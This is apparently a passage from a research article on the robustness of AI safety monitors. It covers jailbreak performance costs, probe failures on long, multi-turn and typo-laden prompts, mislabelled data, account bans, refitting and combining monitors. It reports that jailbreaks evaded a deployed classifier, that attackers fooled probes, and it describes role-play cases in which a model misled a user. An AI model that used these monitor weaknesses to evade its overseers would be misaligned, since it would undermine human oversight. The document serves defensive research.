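The evidence on whether stronger models lose less is mixed. Nikolić and colleagues found similarly high losses for most attacks on Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models and found that stronger models lost less. The table shows results averaged over all the jailbreaks. The last column is the average loss over GPQA Diamond and four biology tests, calculated from the paper's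 scores.

| Model | GPQA Diamond, normal | GPQA Diamond, jailbroken | Average loss, five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% | 39.1% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 70.2% | 51.4% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% | 56.6% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 83.3% | 68.5% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 85.9% | 70.9% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 92.4% | 87.3% | 7.7% |

The newer result is probably the better guide to current models, since most of its jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked real safeguards. Zhu and colleagues also found that weaker models often couldn't understand the altered question, which likely explains the trend. But the trend is in capability, which isn't the same as size. The last two rows are for the same model, and the loss fell by a third just because it thought for longer.

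The averages also include many jailbreaks that don't get past current monitors, so they overstate how much model performance a successful attacker loses. The strongest attack in the study evaded Anthropic's deployed classifier 92% to 100% of the time and reduced the models' scores by less than 5%.

Longer tasks may still help the defender somewhat. In a preliminary test, an AI agent built on Opus 4.6 carried out open-ended biology tasks, and nine jailbreaks reduced its score by 40% on average. Zhu and colleagues suggest that small errors build up over many steps, though they didn't test this. If a jailbreak lowered the chance of getting each step right from 95% to 90%, the chance of completing ten steps without an error would fall from 60% to 35%. However, one of the nine jailbreaks reduced the agent's score by only 1.7%, and an attacker would prefer that one if it also got past the monitor.

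An attacker also needs a useful answer from the model, which may help a probe in a way it doesn't help a separate text classifier. The model has to understand a request to answer it well, and that understanding has to be somewhere in its activations. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* similarly argues that it's much harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its output. If so, a stronger model that understands a disguised request might also make the harmful intent easier for a probe to detect. This is plausible, but a model can represent the intent clearly without representing it along the direction the probe measures. Bailey and colleagues' attackers, who had more access than ordinary users, fooled probes and usually still got harmful answers.

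### Disputed labels

People often disagree about whether a request is harmful or an answer is deceptive, so some of a monitor's apparent failures are disagreements about the correct label. This is less of a problem for image classifiers, because people agree on whether a photograph shows a horse, at least until an attack distorts it into something else.

Deception is the harder case. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers don't yet have the examples they need to test a detector of strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. For example, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned a reflex, with no aim of misleading her.

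Role-play causes similar trouble. In one test scenario, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent with a security breach to hide, and assured the President that the documents were safe. It also described its rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. The test's rules would count the assurance as dishonest, but the model may have taken the prompt as a request for fiction. In another experiment, the team told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to convince the model otherwise. They think the prompt had changed what the model believed about itself, in which case calling itself Qwen was not a lie.

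Better models may make the problem worse. When the team asked several Google models whether such scenarios looked like real instructions, the larger and newer ones generally rated most of them unconvincing. A developer could instead use cases where a model writes out its plan to deceive. Those labels are much clearer, but a detector that does well on them might only be detecting the written plan.

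Harmful requests are easier to label, but still difficult. Kramár and colleagues suspect that labelling errors explain some of their monitors' poor results, and their figures are consistent with this. They tested 16 monitors on short attack prompts, and every one missed at least 8.1%. Even the oversensitive probe that flagged 70% of harmless security conversations missed 8.35% of the attacks. This could be because some of the "attacks" were harmless or ambiguous, although the monitors could also all be missing the same real attacks.

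Wrong labels can hide improvements in a monitor. Suppose 5% of the requests labelled harmful are really harmless, and monitors correctly let them through. A monitor that misses 10% of the truly harmful requests will have a measured miss rate of 14.5%, while one that misses only 1% will measure about 6%. The miss rate has fallen tenfold, but the measured rate has fallen by a factor of less than 2.5. Measured miss rates could therefore level off as models get larger, even if their monitors keep improving.

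### Failures without an attacker

Image benchmarks usually take their test pictures from the same source as their training pictures. A monitor on a public product must also handle text unlike its training data, and it can fail on that text even if nobody is attacking the monitor or training the model against it.

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes only on fairly short prompts, then tested them on much longer ones. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens and were mostly code, and the team built the harmful ones in much the same way. They also tested conversations that started innocently and became malicious over several turns. The table shows the share of attacks each monitor missed.

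| Monitor | Short prompts | Long prompts | Several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages its scores over all the tokens. If 100 harmful tokens score 5 each and 899,900 harmless ones score −1 each, the average is −0.9993, almost the same as the −1 that an entirely harmless prompt would get. An attention probe weights some tokens more than others, but it can still miss a short harmful passage among so many harmless tokens.

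The selected probe instead takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest, so a harmful passage counts as much in a long prompt as in a short one. But a long prompt also has more chances to cause a false alarm. If one harmless window in a million scored above the threshold, and windows were independent, a harmless prompt with 900,000 windows would have a 59% chance of being flagged. The selected probe flagged only 1.2% of harmless long prompts, while a probe that relied on single high-scoring tokens flagged 82%.

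Training on long prompts also worked, but it took 22 times the resources of training on short ones. Neither solution helped much with multi-turn conversations, even though the training data included some. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about half as many attacks in these conversations as the selected probe, but raised more false alarms on similar harmless ones.

Much smaller changes can matter too. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B to detect malicious prompts, using 29 datasets. They added an average of 3.3 ordinary typing errors to each test message, such as a wrong letter or a missing full stop. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the share of malicious messages the probe caught fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, so it missed more than five times as many. Its AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, so a developer who checked only AUROC would hardly have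 noticed the problem.

The probe was vulnerable because it read a single token at the end of the message. A typo rotated the activation at its own position by roughly 50 degrees, but most of the effect disappeared within about ten tokens. Adding the same short text after each message and applying the probe there reduced the loss from 12 percentage points to 0.6. Training on messages with typos reduced it only to 3.7.

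New kinds of text reduced the probes' performance more than typos did. When David and colleagues held out one dataset at a time and tested on it, average AUROC fell to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the type of probe. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), probes that detect mistakes in answers to financial questions similarly lost 0.07 to 0.16 AUROC when moved from one set of questions to another.

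How a probe combines tokens and what its training data contain clearly matter a lot in these experiments. None of them compared monitors across model sizes, so they can't show whether size matters more or less.

### Secrecy, bans and refitting

In the image benchmarks, the attacker knows everything about the classifier and can make as many attempts as their computing power allows. A company can hide its monitor's details from outside users and limit how many attempts they make.

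Keeping a monitor secret helps, but attacks often work on classifiers they weren't designed for. In Nakkiran's experiments, ordinary attacks on one image network also fooled a newly trained one about half the time. An attacker can also learn something about a hidden monitor from its decisions, and the attack that reliably got past Anthropic's classifier needed no access to its internals. If the monitored model's weights are public, an attacker can study the model's activations even if the probe is secret.

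Limits on repeated attempts may help more. Suppose each attempt has a probability p of getting a harmful answer and a probability f of setting off the alarm, and the model simply refuses the rest. If the company closes an account after m alarms, the chance of at least one success on that account is

1 − (f / (p + f))^m

If each attempt has a 2% chance of succeeding (p) and an 18% chance of raising an alarm (f), and the third alarm gets the account banned, an attacker has a 27% chance of succeeding before the ban. Without a limit on alarms, a patient attacker would eventually succeed. But an attacker with ten accounts would have a 96% chance even with the limit, so how well bans work depends on how well the company can stop people from opening new accounts.

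Tests such as Anthropic's bounty programme leave this protection out. Anthropic's query count included only testers who had triggered refusals on more than 5% of their queries, and a company could easily close an ordinary account with that record. The programme may therefore understate how hard the system is to defeat in practice.

Bans also affect honest users. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 1,000 harmless queries has about a 1.4% chance of setting off at least three alarms, if false alarms are independent. They probably aren't, since a biologist or security researcher will set off far more than most people. Automatic bans could therefore disproportionately affect legitimate experts.

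Developers can also refit a monitor after it fails, which is easy with something as small as a probe. If attackers take an average time A to find a new way through and the developer takes a time D to notice and fix it, the monitor is open for a share

D / (A + D)

of the time. If A is 30 hours and D is 10 hours, that is 25%. If the fix takes a week, it's 85%. Noticing the failure may be the slow part, since a successful attack sets off no alarm. Refitting also gives little protection against the next attack, as Bailey and colleagues found when they kept retraining their probes.

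### Two monitors with different errors

A second monitor is most useful when it catches what the first one misses. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models make the same mistake. Applied to monitors with miss rates m₁ and m₂, it becomes

both miss = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each monitor misses 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, both miss 1%. With a correlation of 0.28, both miss 3.5%, and with a correlation of 1, the second monitor adds nothing. (Flagging whatever either monitor flags also increases false alarms, so a fair comparison has to adjust the thresholds.)

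A probe and a text classifier seem to work well together. On recorded jailbreak attempts, *Constitutional Classifiers++* found a lower rank correlation between the scores of a probe and a separate classifier than between those of two separate classifiers, even though all were trained on the same kind of data. Averaging the probe's score with the small classifier's gave the lowest attack success rate of any combination tested, substantially lower than either alone. Adding a second text classifier instead brought only a modest gain. The team chose the weights for the average using the same attacks it reported results on, which makes the combination look slightly better than it is, but equal weights did almost as well.

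Running the text classifier only when the probe flagged an input preserved the advantage, beating the small classifier alone with about a hundredth of its compute. Kramár and colleagues also found that sending about 8% of prompts from a probe to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer errors than using either monitor alone, though the margins of error were wide.

This way of saving compute lets an attacker succeed by fooling only the probe, because the text classifier never sees a request that the probe scores low enough. Running both monitors on everything would prevent this but lose most of the savings. An attacker who adapts to both monitors may also find requests that fool them together, and we can't tell from the correlation on recorded attacks how hard that would be.

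Some pairs of monitors are less complementary. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters judge whether claims were true, and compared the models' answers with probes on their activations. Errors were about as correlated between two probes (0.28) as between two models' answers (0.25). Choosing models from different families lowered the correlation for one type of probe from 0.36 to 0.26, but reduced shared mistakes only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another type of probe, shared mistakes rose slightly. Each monitor's accuracy can therefore matter as much as how different the two monitors are.

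Combining monitors may also help less as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models' errors become more similar as their capabilities rise, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations among more accurate models. Both studied what models write, so the result may not hold for a probe paired with a text classifier. If it does hold, combined monitors could still improve, but more slowly. For example, if each monitor's miss rate falls from 10% to 5% while the correlation between their misses rises from 0.25 to 0.5, the share of attacks that both miss falls from 3.3% to 2.6%. It would have fallen to 1.4% if the correlation had stayed the same.

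### Which way each difference pushes

The last column of this table is the least certain, because almost none of the evidence comes from comparing monitors on models that differ only in size.

| Difference | Direction | Strength of the evidence | Should the effect grow with model size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker needs a useful answer | Helps the defender | Good that jailbreaks often cost accuracy; the strongest known attack costs very little | No, it probably shrinks as models become more capable |
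| Labels are uncertain | Makes robustness harder to measure, and can hide improvements | Good for deception, mostly from arguments and case studies; suggestive for harmful requests | Perhaps for deception, since stronger models more often doubt test scenarios |
| Unfamiliar text breaks monitors | Hurts the defender | Strong, from several models and kinds of text | Unknown |
| The monitor is secret | Helps the defender | Weak; attacks can succeed without inside access | No clear reason to expect it |
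| The company limits repeated attempts | Helps the defender | Weak; mostly calculation, and it depends on how easily attackers get new accounts | No clear reason to expect it |
| Several monitors work together | Helps the defender | Moderate on recorded attacks, weak on attackers who adapt | No, it may shrink if errors become more alike |
| The developer refits after a failure | Helps the defender | Good for known attacks, poor for new ones | No clear reason to expect it |
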